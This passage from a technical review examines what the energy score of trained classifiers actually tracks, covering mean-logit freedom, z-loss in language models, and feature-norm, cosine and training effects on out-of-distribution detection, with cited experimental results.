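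A small gradient step taken directly on the logits puts this to the test. With step size ε, logit k changes by ε(y_k − p_k). The derivative of S with respect to logit k is p_k, so to first order the score changes by

ε · (p_y − sum_k p_k²).

For the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the sum of squares is 0.54. If class 1 is correct, the bracket is 0.7 − 0.54 = +0.16, so the score rises and the energy falls. If class 2 is correct, the bracket is −0.34, and if class 3 is correct, it is −0.44, so in both cases the training step raises the energy of the training example.

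The sum of squares is an average of the probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves, so it cannot exceed the largest one. A correctly classified example therefore always gains score, unless all classes are tied. A misclassified example can gain or lose score. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 and the second class correct, the bracket is +0.005, so the score rises. If the correct class has a probability below 1/K, the score always falls. The conclusion about energy on the training data assumes that the correct class dominates, and it is mostly right because modern networks end up classifying nearly all their training images correctly.

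Common inputs receive more training steps, but this does not make energy track density, because the size and direction of the push also depend on the labels. Suppose that inputs with the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) belong to the three classes in those proportions. The average push is then 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.34 − 0.1 × 0.44, which is zero, so further training does not lower the energy of such inputs, however common they are. For inputs whose label is certain, the push stays positive but shrinks. When the correct class has a probability of 0.99, the bracket is only about 0.01.

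The argument also lacks a comparison with inputs outside the training set. Real training steps change weights, not logits, and all inputs share the weights. Consider a step on the last layer alone, using a training image x with label y. For another image x′, the score changes in proportion to

(h(x) · h(x′) + 1) · [p_y(x′) − sum_k p_k(x) p_k(x′)].

Many networks have features that are never negative, which makes the first factor positive. Suppose a training image of a cat has the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the correct label 1, for cat, and an unfamiliar image has the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The second factor is then 0.6 − 0.49 = +0.11. A training step that lowers the energy of the cat image therefore also lowers the energy of the unfamiliar image, which the network also classifies as a cat, by an amount that depends on the overlap between the two feature vectors.

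When the mean logit is zero, the score is at least log K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, this minimum is 2.30. Most inputs start near it because a freshly initialised network usually gives every class a similar probability. If the network later favours some classes over others for an input, that input's score rises, whether or not the input resembles the training data. A detector needs scores to rise further for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, and the argument about training energy is no reason to expect that.

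### Image content in the mean logit

The conservation law applies to the weights, but a small w̄ can still pick up some property of the images. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a relevant experiment in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*. To find out how much of an image can be recovered from its logits, they trained a generator, a network that produces images, to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from only the logit vector and random noise. A second network judged whether each 64 × 64 reconstruction looked real and matched the logits.

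They did this separately for a standard ResNet-152 and for a "robust" one, trained adversarially to withstand small image changes designed to cause mistakes. The reconstructions from both networks kept colours, textures and backgrounds that are irrelevant to the class. Those from the robust network were closer to the originals. In a small comparison with four people and 64 images, the viewers preferred them 76.5% of the time.

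They then added the same constant to every logit and reconstructed the image again with the same noise, so any change in the picture came from what the generator had learned to associate with the mean logit. For the robust network, shifts of up to 0.3 in either direction mainly altered contrast and sharpness, with subtle effects on shape. In one hockey scene, three players merged into one. For the standard network, shifts of up to 0.1 had a much weaker effect. Positive shifts changed some colours, and large negative ones removed some content.

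A second test ran in the other direction. It changed the brightness of real images, computed the logits of the altered versions, and found the single constant that best restored the original logits. The constant grew steadily with brightness for the robust network. For the standard network, the relationship was much weaker, and the constant rose and then fell. Sharpness correlated with the constant in both networks, though the shifts were far larger in the robust one.

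The mean logit of a trained classifier isn't pure noise, because it is linked to an image's contrast, sharpness and brightness. The loss does nothing to create this link, so Teterwak and colleagues attribute it to an inductive bias of the training procedure. The evidence comes from one network of each kind, and much of it from looking at pictures. Even if the link holds more generally, these features are very different from the probability of an image.

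When the logits were shifted by more than 0.1 in either direction, the reconstructions from the standard network lost their meaningful content, probably because the generator's training had included almost no logits with such a mean. That would fit a mean logit that varies very little between natural images. If so, image content does affect the free constant in a standard classifier, but it changes the energy score only by tenths of a unit.

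### z-loss and language models

Some training recipes do not leave the constant to the optimiser. They add a penalty called z-loss to the cross-entropy, usually

10⁻⁴ · (log Z)².

The penalty's name can be confusing because Z in this literature is the softmax denominator for a single input, not the normalising constant over all inputs. Log Z is therefore S(x), and the penalty is a small multiple of the squared energy score. In a language model, the input is the text so far, so each next-token prediction has its own score.

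Penalising log Z began as a way to save computation. *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models* (2015) credits Andreas and Klein with a squared penalty that pushes log Z towards zero. A word's logit is then close to its log-probability, so there is no need to sum over the whole vocabulary. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) traces the use of this penalty, called z-loss, against unstable training to Chowdhery and colleagues, who trained Google's PaLM model. The paper reproduced the instability in small models with high learning rates. Towards the end of training, the logits became very negative and the loss diverged. Adding z-loss prevented the divergence.

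In exact arithmetic, the softmax cancels a drift shared by all the logits, but in practice the drift can still harm training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) traces the damage to rounding. Language models usually train in BF16, a 16-bit number format whose neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2 but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If 1,025 is subtracted from both logits, BF16 rounds the results to the same number, and both probabilities become 0.5.

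Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters for an unusually long time at a deliberately high learning rate. All five runs failed late in training when the last layer used the usual mixed BF16 format, but none of the five failed when it used 32-bit arithmetic. Swapping Adam for SGD with momentum on the last layer alone also prevented the failures and kept the logits from growing. Z-loss did the same, as did subtracting the average embedding after each step.

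Of these remedies, z-loss has the most direct effect on the energy score. Its gradient with respect to logit k is 2 · 10⁻⁴ · S(x) · p_k, and these gradients sum to 2 · 10⁻⁴ · S(x) instead of zero, so the penalty moves the mean logit even under SGD. The penalty is weak, but cross-entropy does not oppose this movement because adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. A sufficiently flexible network can minimise both losses by setting every logit to log p_k, which makes the energy score zero on all training inputs. In the terms of the proof, z-loss identifies the free constant by selecting the solution with q(x) = 1.

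When S(x) = 0, the identity gives a mean logit of −log K − KL(u || p), which is negative. For a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, the mean logit is −10.8 when all tokens are equally probable and lower for any other prediction. Stollenwerk and colleagues did find that models trained with z-loss settle at negative mean logits.

Some developers still use the penalty. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of language models, gives the formula with the usual coefficient of 10⁻⁴. Stollenwerk and colleagues also list it in Chameleon and Olmo 3. Chen and colleagues report that the latest recipe of Marin, an open model-building project, includes the penalty and gets substantially worse results without it. Gemma 2 instead limits the logits to a fixed range.

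Two reports from developers show that the energy is only loosely tied to the rest of training. The OLMo team compared two implementations of z-loss that computed the same penalty but passed back different gradients. The difference was so stark that they abandoned one run and retrained from the point where the difference began, although they had seen no effect on cross-entropy or later task performance. *PLaMo-100B* (2024), a report on a Japanese language model, says that when a bug or other problem disrupted training, the z-loss often changed more than the other losses or the task results did. The developers monitored it for that reason, though they were unsure whether it stabilised anything.

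This is a problem for recent work that uses the log-sum-exp of next-token logits, or the raw logits, to measure a model's uncertainty. In a model trained with z-loss, the score is close to zero on ordinary text by design, and a departure in either direction could come from unfamiliar text or imperfect fitting. In a model trained with Adam and no penalty, the score also contains a drift that depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so its level means little across models. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, the average logit of the tokens the model produced, to detect wrong answers. A token's logit is its log-probability plus S(x), so under a well-fitted z-loss this measure is the average log-probability. On questions where all the sampled answers agreed in meaning, the paper reports AUROCs of 59% to 67% for telling right answers from wrong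 ones, against 50% for semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between answers and is always zero in such cases. This shows that the logits carry some signal about errors, but not that the signal is missing from the softmax. A fairer baseline would be the average log-probability of the same tokens.

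## What the score follows in trained classifiers

Cross-entropy does not constrain the energy score, but every trained network still computes one for each image. Researchers have measured what this score varies with. Most of their measurements concern parts of the score, so it helps to separate those parts first.

The score exceeds the largest logit by only 0.69 at a softmax confidence of 0.5 and by 0.11 at a confidence of 0.9. *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) measured the largest logit's share of the score in networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In a ResNet-50, the average share was 97.6% for familiar images and 92.3% for unfamiliar ones. In ConvNeXt-B, a newer design, it was 94.3% and 87.9%.

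These shares depend on the mean logit, so rankings are a better test. In *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Xiang (2023) used the largest logit alone as a detector, and it performed almost as well as the energy score. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, its average AUROC was 80.96%, against 81.08% for the energy score. With ImageNet, the figures were 86.60% and 87.07%.

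*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, on average, familiar images have a higher largest logit and unfamiliar images have higher logits for the classes the network did not predict. When the mean logit is near zero, the second pattern follows from the first. For example, if ten logits average zero and the largest is 9, the other nine must average −1.

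### Norm, angle and bias

The largest logit has parts of its own. If k is the predicted class and θ is the angle between its weight vector and the feature vector, then

f_k(x) = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h(x)‖ · cos θ + b_k.

The first factor is the length of the class's weight vector, and the second is the feature norm. The cosine is 1 when the weight and feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

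The cat image had the feature vector (2, 1), whose length is 2.24. The weight vector for cat, (1, 0), has length 1, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 0.894, and there is no bias, so the logit is 2 and the score is 2.35. Doubling the features to (4, 2) keeps the angle the same and raises the largest logit to 4 and the score to 4.13. Doubling them again raises the logit to 8 and the score to 8.02. The network predicts cat each time, with a confidence of 0.705, 0.879 and 0.982. As the confidence grows, each doubling of the features comes closer to doubling the score. If the features shrank to zero, every logit would be zero and the score would be log 3, or 1.10.

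Biases matter little in practice. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, measured them in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. The bias vector's norm was between 0.05 and 0.35, about 2% to 4% of the weight matrix's spectral norm. They also found a correlation across images, with the norm of the logit vector roughly proportional to the feature norm.

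Zhang and Xiang treat the weight norms as equal for all classes because earlier work found that they become nearly identical late in training. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) points out that where the norms differ, an unfamiliar image scores higher simply by being assigned to a class with a longer weight vector or a larger bias. *TriScore* measures the same effect at the logits, as class-wise offsets, and subtracts it. It applies this correction to the score after training, and recommends the corrected energy as one of three combined signals, not as a replacement for the ordinary energy score. Class offsets probably add noise to the score, but this is weak evidence that they account for much of it.

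### Which part separates the images

Zhang and Xiang tested the two remaining factors, the feature norm and the cosine, as separate detectors. They trained a small WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and tested it against six unfamiliar datasets, including textures, house numbers and scenes. They repeated the test after changing the loss, the last layer or both. Focal loss gives more weight to training images that the network classifies poorly, and center loss pulls the features of each class towards their mean. During training, a cosine classifier computes its logits from the angle alone, so a longer feature vector cannot lower the loss.

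| Last layer and loss | AUROC of cosine | AUROC of norm | AUROC of largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 81.78 | 56.93 | 80.96 |
| Ordinary, focal | 81.52 | 43.85 | 80.18 |
| Ordinary, center | 78.96 | 64.88 | 78.98 |
| Cosine, cross-entropy | 84.14 | 76.39 | 82.53 |
| Cosine, focal | 90.90 | 69.85 | 83.41 |
| Cosine, center | 77.40 | 89.85 | 89.62 |

Under ordinary training (the first row), nearly all of the largest logit's detection performance comes from the cosine, and the norm alone is not much better than guessing (50%). Zhang and Xiang conclude that the norm worsens the largest logit's performance. In the first row it does so by only 0.8 points, and adding a suitably weighted norm to the cosine raised the AUROC slightly, to 82.34%. So the norm contains some information that the cosine lacks, and multiplying the two is a poor way to use it.

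The rest of the table comes from interventions, and I would put more weight on it than on the first row alone.

With focal loss, the norm's detection score fell below 50%, so unfamiliar images tended to have longer features than familiar ones. With a cosine classifier, the norm became the better detector by 12 points under center loss, but the cosine was better by 21 points under focal loss, where the norm did make the largest logit a worse detector. All six networks learned the same classes from the same photographs, so the input density was the same for all of them. Which part of the score separates familiar from unfamiliar images therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained.

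The norm also depends on where in the network one measures it. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared norms across blocks, or groups of layers. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers had low norms in every block except the last, where their norms overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images. To choose a block without unfamiliar images, they cut each training image into nine pieces, shuffled the pieces, and picked the block with the highest ratio of the original image's norm to the shuffled image's norm. This method picked the second-to-last block for three of the six networks, an earlier block for VGG11, and the last block for VGG16 and MobileNetV3.

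They then replaced the norm of the last block with that of the chosen block and recomputed the energy score. Its average FPR95 fell from 29.66% to 17.59% for ResNet18, from 28.65% to 24.01% for a WideResNet and from 46.46% to 35.42% for VGG11. The replacement changed the score but not the trained weights, and the result is consistent with Zhang and Xiang's view that the final norm can hurt detection.

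The norms of the earlier blocks partly follow visual complexity. Yu and colleagues found that detailed room scenes had higher norms than CIFAR-10 images in the early blocks, while plain house numbers had lower ones. The chosen norm in ResNet18, used alone as a detector, had an FPR95 of 7.13% on house numbers, compared with 30.47% for the energy score. On Places365, whose scenes are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, it did worse than the energy score, at 62.54% compared with 43.67%. The link with complexity is a correlation, but it conflicts with reading the norm as a pixel density, because the generative model Glow gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, while their norms are lower.

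### Comparing the norm with a fitted density

The last layer works on features, so pixel density may be the wrong comparison. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) trained a normalizing flow on the feature vectors of a ResNet18 classifier for CIFAR-10. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that computes an exact density for each input. They plotted each image's log density under the flow against its feature norm.

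The energy score showed no correlation with the flow's density on the raw feature vectors. A very long feature vector is rare, so the flow can give it a low density even if the image is a perfect picture of a cat, while its energy score indicates that the image is especially familiar.

Scaling every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the flow revealed a strong correlation between how common an image's feature direction was and how long its feature vector had been before scaling. This is the most favourable evidence here for some link between the energy score and a density, though it concerns the density of feature directions and comes from a plot for one classifier. The classifier was also more often right about images with common directions, so the link could arise because those images are easy to classify.

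The energy score and the flow's density differ in which images they detect well, which suggests that they do not measure the same thing. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the flow reached an AUROC of 98.20% on textures, against 86.80% for the energy score. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the energy score did better, with 90.62% against 81.75% for the flow. Fitting the flow more closely did not improve detection. In one example, its AUROC fell from 96.1% early in training to 84.4% after about a thousand epochs.

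### Feature changes that leave the score alone

Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) prove in *FEVER-OOD* that some changes in the features cannot affect the energy score. Suppose an unfamiliar image has the features of a familiar one plus some difference δ. The logit of class k changes by w_k · δ. If δ is at right angles to the weight vectors of all the classes, the logits stay the same, and so do the energy score and the class probabilities.

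Two feature vectors produce the same logits, and therefore the same energy score, when their difference lies in the null space of the last layer's weight matrix. The dimension of this null space is the number of features minus the rank of the matrix, and the rank cannot exceed the number of classes. A network with 512 features and ten classes therefore has at least 502 independent directions in which the features can change without changing the score.

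If the cat network had a third feature with a weight of zero for every class, the feature vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2) would produce the same logits and the same score of 2.35. The second vector has a larger norm, 3 instead of 2.24, but a smaller cosine with the cat weights, 0.667 instead of 0.894, so the product of norm and cosine stays at 2. A detector that uses only the cosine would distinguish the two vectors. This may be one reason the cosine did slightly better than the largest logit under ordinary training, although Zhang and Xiang did not test that explanation. A density fitted to the features would also distinguish the vectors if the third feature were always near zero in training.

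Isaac-Medina and colleagues also describe a milder version of the problem. The logits respond only weakly to movement in some directions outside the null space, and the smallest nonzero singular value of the weight matrix measures the weakest response. To address this, they tried a penalty that raises this value and an extra linear layer that reduces the number of features before the final layer. With these techniques, the average FPR95 of Dream-OOD, a method that trains on artificial outliers, fell from 39.98% to 35.93% on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

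That experiment was an intervention, but on networks whose training already used the energy, so it provides little evidence about ordinary classifiers. The extra layer also cannot remove the whole network's null space, because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, and together they still map several hundred features to one logit per class. Any benefit from the extra layer must come from its effect on training.

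The proof does not establish how often unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones mainly in these directions. Comparisons by Zhang and Xiang provide some indirect evidence. They include ViM, a detector that combines the logits with a measure of how far the features stray from the main directions of the training features. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection, ViM had an AUROC of 91.25% on textures, against 75.80% for the energy score, but only 79.08% on cropped scenes from LSUN, against 93.53%. The directions that ViM measures need not lie in the null space, but the result for textures suggests that the features contain useful information that the energy score misses.

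A logit also loses information when positive and negative contributions to it cancel. The largest logit is 10 whether its positive and negative contributions total 11 and −1 or 30 and −20. Kim and colleagues computed the negative share of the total and found that it tended to be larger for unfamiliar images in all the networks they tested. The energy score cannot use this correlation because the logit contains only the sum of the contributions.

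### How training changes the norm

Cross-entropy rewards long logit vectors. To see when, multiply all the logits of a training example by a number slightly above 1. The loss then changes at the rate

sum_k p_k f_k − f_y,

which is the average logit, weighted by the class probabilities, minus the correct logit. For the cat image this is 1.64 − 2 = −0.36, so longer features lower the loss. If the same image had the label dog, the rate would be 1.64 − 1 = +0.64, and shorter features would lower the loss. An average cannot exceed the largest logit, so for a correctly classified example greater length never hurts, and it helps unless all the logits are tied.

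*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument for correctly classified examples and tracks the length of the logit vectors over training. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average length kept growing and ended at 12.80 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.91 for images of house numbers, which the network never trained on. The energy score therefore depends on how long the network trained as well as on what is in the image.

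Shrinking the logits is not enough to improve detection. When Wei and colleagues penalized the length of the logit vector, the average lengths fell to 1.90 and 1.74, but the AUROC of softmax confidence also fell, from 91.55% to 73.27%. The penalty had shortened both kinds of vector almost equally.

Their method, logit normalisation, divides each logit vector by its length during training and then by a fixed temperature of 0.04, so the softmax always receives a vector of length 25. They use the original logits for detection. These logit vectors had an average length of 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for house numbers, a ratio of 3 instead of 1.2. The energy score's average FPR95 over six unfamiliar collections fell from 26.82% to 19.14%.

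The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because they also changed the temperature of the energy score to 0.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. They had reason to, because at temperature 1, with ten classes and a mean logit of zero, a logit vector of length 1.48 gives a score of at most about 2.47, barely above the minimum of 2.30.

With logit normalisation, the loss depends only on the direction of the logit vector. Adding the same number to all the logits of an input now changes the loss, but multiplying them all by any positive number changes neither the loss nor the prediction. The new loss therefore doesn't determine the energy score either. Yet the length of the logit vector separates the two collections better than before, even though it has no effect on the loss.

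Other researchers have found similar results by normalising features. *T2FNorm*, by Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, scaled the feature vectors to a fixed length during training and used the unscaled ones for detection. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average unscaled norm was between 0.9 and 1 for familiar images and 0.15 for unfamiliar ones. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) also normalised the features and obtained competitive detection after only 60 epochs of training a ResNet-18. Zhang and Xiang's cosine classifier raised the AUROC of the norm from 56.93% to 76.39%. These studies all changed the training, and the norm became more informative when the loss stopped using it. This makes it hard to argue that the norm is informative because cross-entropy fits it to something.

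Logit normalisation lowers accuracy slightly and removes some detail from the features. Ding and colleagues found that the features of a normalised network varied in only a few directions. They also argue that dividing the logits by their length is nearly the same as dividing by the features' distance from the origin, which encourages the features to collapse towards the origin. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.30% with logit normalisation and 95.06% with cross-entropy.

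The extended version divides the logits by the average distance from the feature vector to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, this distance is zero on a 503-dimensional set instead of at one point, so the features are less constrained. Accuracy after 200 epochs was 95.11%, about the same as the 95.10% reached with cross-entropy.

The gains in detection were uneven. On ImageNet, with softmax confidence as the score, the AUROC for unfamiliar images far from the training data was 85.23% with cross-entropy, 91.54% with logit normalisation and 93.19% with the extended version. For unfamiliar images near the training data, it was 76.02%, 74.62% and 76.88%. Apart from the effect of the small biases, doubling a feature vector's length does not change the extended loss, so this loss also leaves the norm unconstrained.

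There is less evidence about more routine training choices, such as training length and weight decay. *Unleashing Mask* reports that networks in several settings detected unfamiliar inputs better at an intermediate stage of training than at the end, and attributes part of the decline to learning atypical training examples. Weight decay should limit the growth of the norm, but the CIFAR experiments by Wei and colleagues, Zhang and Xiang, Yu and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues all used a coefficient of 0.0005, so they can't show how much weight decay matters.

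Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly uncertain labels. With ten classes and the common setting of 0.1, the target probability is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. A network that matches these targets with a mean logit of zero would give every training image a score of 4.15, whether the image is typical or rare.

### Ease of classification

The rate at which the loss changes with feature length also suggests that easy images should score higher than hard ones, even when all of them come from the training distribution. Training lengthens the features of images that the network classifies correctly and can shorten those of images it gets wrong.

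Akhavan Attar and colleagues found this pattern across the whole CIFAR-100 test set. They defined an image's difficulty as the rank of its correct class among the network's predictions, so a correctly classified image has a difficulty of 1. As difficulty increased, the distribution of energy scores from a ResNet-56 shifted downwards. Because all the images came from one familiar dataset, a difference in their source cannot explain this correlation.

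They also state a theorem that the average score strictly decreases with difficulty for a classifier trained to convergence on representative data. The shift proof shows that this cannot hold in general, so the theorem needs a further assumption about how training sets the per-input constant.

Their application works without any theorem. A conformal method gives each class a score for how badly it fits the image and includes every class that scores below a threshold. Akhavan Attar and colleagues multiply these scores by a number that grows with the energy score, so more classes are included when the energy score is low. With RAPS, a standard conformal method, and a target of including the right class 99% of the time, this reduced the average set for CIFAR-100 from 30.88 classes to 23.63. At a target of 90%, the average stayed at 3.13. This intervention shows that the energy score contains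 usable information about how hard an image is to classify, at least when the target is strict.

The same property causes errors in detectors of unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) compared how well several detectors separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had classified correctly, and from those it had misclassified. Every detector's failures were concentrated on the misclassified images. A photograph of a cat that the network mistakes for a dog comes from the familiar data, but it is among the familiar images most likely to fall below the threshold.

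## Why unfamiliar inputs often score low, and when they do not

Unfamiliar images tend to have lower energy scores than familiar ones, although the loss does not require this. When the mean logit is near zero, the score cannot fall below log K, and it reaches that floor when all the logits are equal. We can therefore explain the tendency without a density if we can explain why familiar images produce more widely spread logits than unfamiliar ones.

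### Features that training hardly moves

In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) study how features move during training to explain why unfamiliar inputs often score low. They trained LeNet, a small image network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and also fed it pictures of clothes, which it never trained on. At the start of training, the features of both sets lay close to a single point. The digits' features then moved away quickly, while those of the clothes stayed near it.

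Because all images share the network's weights, training on the images x_1, ..., x_M also moves the features F(x) of any other image x. For very small steps, they move at the rate

dF(x)/dt = −sum_m Θ(x, x_m) · ∂L/∂F(x_m),

where L is the loss and Θ(x, x_m) measures how far the features of the two images depend on the same weights. The earlier calculation for a step on the last layer had the same form, with the overlap between two feature vectors in place of Θ. An image that has little in common with any training image hardly moves.

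A sum of similarities to the training data resembles a kernel density estimate, which scores an input by adding up its similarity to every training example, with the same positive weight for each. Here, the weight is instead a loss gradient, which points in different directions for different classes and shrinks once the network classifies the example well. With two classes, the network's output for an input equally similar to both can stay at its initial value because the two classes' contributions cancel, even if such inputs are common.

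Huang and colleagues restrict their claim to inputs with "bounded norms", and they measure distance from the starting point rather than the energy score. Their detector combines distances from several layers, using weights fitted to 1,000 images from each familiar and unfamiliar collection, so its benchmark results give little evidence about the mechanism on its own. The energy score is low near the starting point only if the trained network also gives nearly equal logits there.

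### A drift towards the average label

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found evidence for something close to this. They compared network outputs with the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction a network could give for every input. Under cross-entropy, this prediction is the share of each class in the training labels.

With ten equally common classes, the constant prediction is 0.1 for each class. If the mean logit is zero, the score is then 2.30, the lowest possible. With unbalanced classes, the constant prediction scores above the minimum. If 98% of the training labels belong to one class and 1% to each of two others, its score is 3.08 at the same mean logit, compared with a minimum of 1.10 for three classes. An unfamiliar input could then score higher than a familiar one that is hard to classify.

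Kang and colleagues tested the drift on eight datasets. To measure how unfamiliar an evaluation set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant solution. The pattern held for photographs with added noise, drawings of familiar classes, and product reviews by new users.

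All of these changes preserve the labels, so a sketch of a dog is still labeled "dog". The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about new classes. The result for reviews is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers kept only the new reviews that the network misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about inputs they misclassify anyway.

Kang and colleagues also traced the drift through the layers. As they rotated digits or added noise to CIFAR-10 images, the signals in the later layers shrank. Training had left the weight matrices responsive mainly to a few directions, and the feature vectors of unfamiliar inputs had smaller components in those directions. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, so that only the biases contributed, the output came close to the constant solution. They saw the same patterns in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet,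 and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

They also prove a theorem for an idealised deep network with two classes, no biases and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Gradient descent with tiny steps drives each weight matrix towards rank one, and a rank-one matrix responds to only one direction in its input. If the features at any layer have little component along that layer's direction, the network's output is small. The theorem makes it plausible that unfamiliar inputs produce small outputs, but it does not guarantee this for any given unfamiliar input, whose features may still align with these directions.

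Some unfamiliar inputs produce larger features instead of smaller ones. When Kang and colleagues altered digits adversarially to make a network misclassify them, the features grew in every layer and the predictions moved away from the constant solution. Impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, had a similar effect on networks that estimate age from photographs of faces, while blurring had the opposite effect. The noisy faces also received higher age estimates. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, in which case the noise would have supplied a feature the network had learned to detect.

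### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

In Zhang and Xiang's measurements, the length of the feature vector was an uncertain guide to familiarity. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation of when it works. For any one input, the layers of a ReLU network above a given hidden layer act like a single matrix that turns that layer's features into logits. Replacing every positive entry of this matrix with +1 and every other entry with −1 gives a cruder classifier hidden in the layer.

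Suppose a layer has the features (3, 0, 1) and the signs for the correct class are (+, −, +). The hidden logit is 3 − 0 + 1 = 4, which equals the L1 norm of the features, the sum of their absolute values. If the signs were (+, +, −), the hidden logit would be only 2. In general, the norm is at least as large as every hidden logit, and it equals the largest one when the active units are exactly those with positive signs for that class. Park and colleagues argue that training produces this match, and they found that the gap between the norm and the largest hidden logit shrank as a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

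The theorem shows that the norm is small for an unfamiliar input if the hidden classifier's confidence is small. It does not prove that the confidence is small, and Park and colleagues rely on other theoretical work for that premise. Their experiments are more informative.

An earlier explanation held that cross-entropy separates the feature norms of familiar and unfamiliar images by making the features of familiar images longer. Park and colleagues tracked these norms during training and found that the gap also appears when weight decay shortens all the features. The features of familiar images therefore don't have to grow, as long as they shrink less than those of unfamiliar images.

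They then trained a ResNet-18 on the same CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of labels:

| Labels | Norm separates training images from unfamiliar ones | Separation carries over to held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| The true classes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate label for each image, with altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| A separate label for each image, without copies | Yes | No |
| Two labels assigned at random | Yes | No |
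| One label for every image | No | No separation to carry over |

This experiment is among the best evidence against reading the norm as a density. The images were the same throughout, so their density was too. Held-out CIFAR-10 images come from the same distribution as the training images, so a good density estimate should score both groups alike. With random labels, the norm distinguished the images the network had memorised. When every image had the same label, the network had no classes to tell apart, and its norm was uninformative. However, these networks computed their logits from the angle between vectors, so the results may not fully carry over to an ordinary last layer.

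Park and colleagues also found that the norm is flawed because it ignores which units are switched off. Two images whose features sum to 12 have the same L1 norm, even if one has 3 active units and the other has 12. But training also leads a network to switch off units that count against the correct class, so the image with fewer active units is more typical of familiar data. Dividing the norm by the number of active units gives 4 for the first image and 1 for the second.

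How much this correction helps depends on the architecture. In an ImageNet network with a projection head (extra layers between the usual features and the output), it raised the average AUROC from 57.99% to 92.32%. With a ResNet-50's usual features, it lowered the average slightly, from 87.09% to 86.33%. The energy score shares the flaw only partly, because an active unit with a negative weight lowers the logit.

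Some architectures remove the feature vector's length before computing the logits. Vision transformers, for example, end with a layer that rescales the features. Park and colleagues added a projection head to a vision transformer and gave the head's output vector a fixed length. The energy score computed from that head had an average AUROC of 66.87%, against 83.26% for softmax confidence. This result comes from only one network, but it is consistent with the view that the energy score depends on differences in length.

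### The absence of learned features

An image could score low because it contains something new that counts against every known class, or because it lacks features that the known classes normally have. The familiarity hypothesis favours the second explanation. A trained network has detectors for features such as fur, wheels and wings, and if an object triggers few of them, its largest logit is small. Under this hypothesis, the object's new features may not affect the score at all.

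The researchers who proposed the hypothesis tested it on photographs that came with an outline of the main object. They trained a network on eight kinds of object and held out seven others. They blurred the object in each photograph of the eight known kinds to find out which features depended on it. Then they calculated how much each feature contributed to the largest logit for 857 photographs of the held-out kinds.

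In the photograph with the lowest logit, the features that normally respond to the object and favour the predicted class accounted for 6.23 of the logit's shortfall from the class average. Features that are normally inactive when the object is present, and count against the class when active, accounted for another 1.11, and all other features together accounted for less than 0.2. Across the 857 photographs, the first group explained nearly all the variation in the logit.

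Which features "favour" a class depends on the per-input constant. However, the researchers point out that each feature's weights summed to almost zero over the classes, because training started from small weights and used weight decay.

They also made three predictions. The first was that the largest logit would detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis distance. The largest logit uses only the features relevant to each class, while the Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the nearest class average and weighs them in the same way for every class. With six known and four new classes from CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 88.3% for the largest logit and 59.7% for the Mahalanobis distance.

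The second prediction was that hiding a familiar object would make it look unfamiliar. Blurring the known objects cut the AUROC of the largest logit from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to random guessing. The third prediction was that a network with a richer set of features would detect new classes better. With ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100, also training on the other 80 classes raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score used only the ten known logits.

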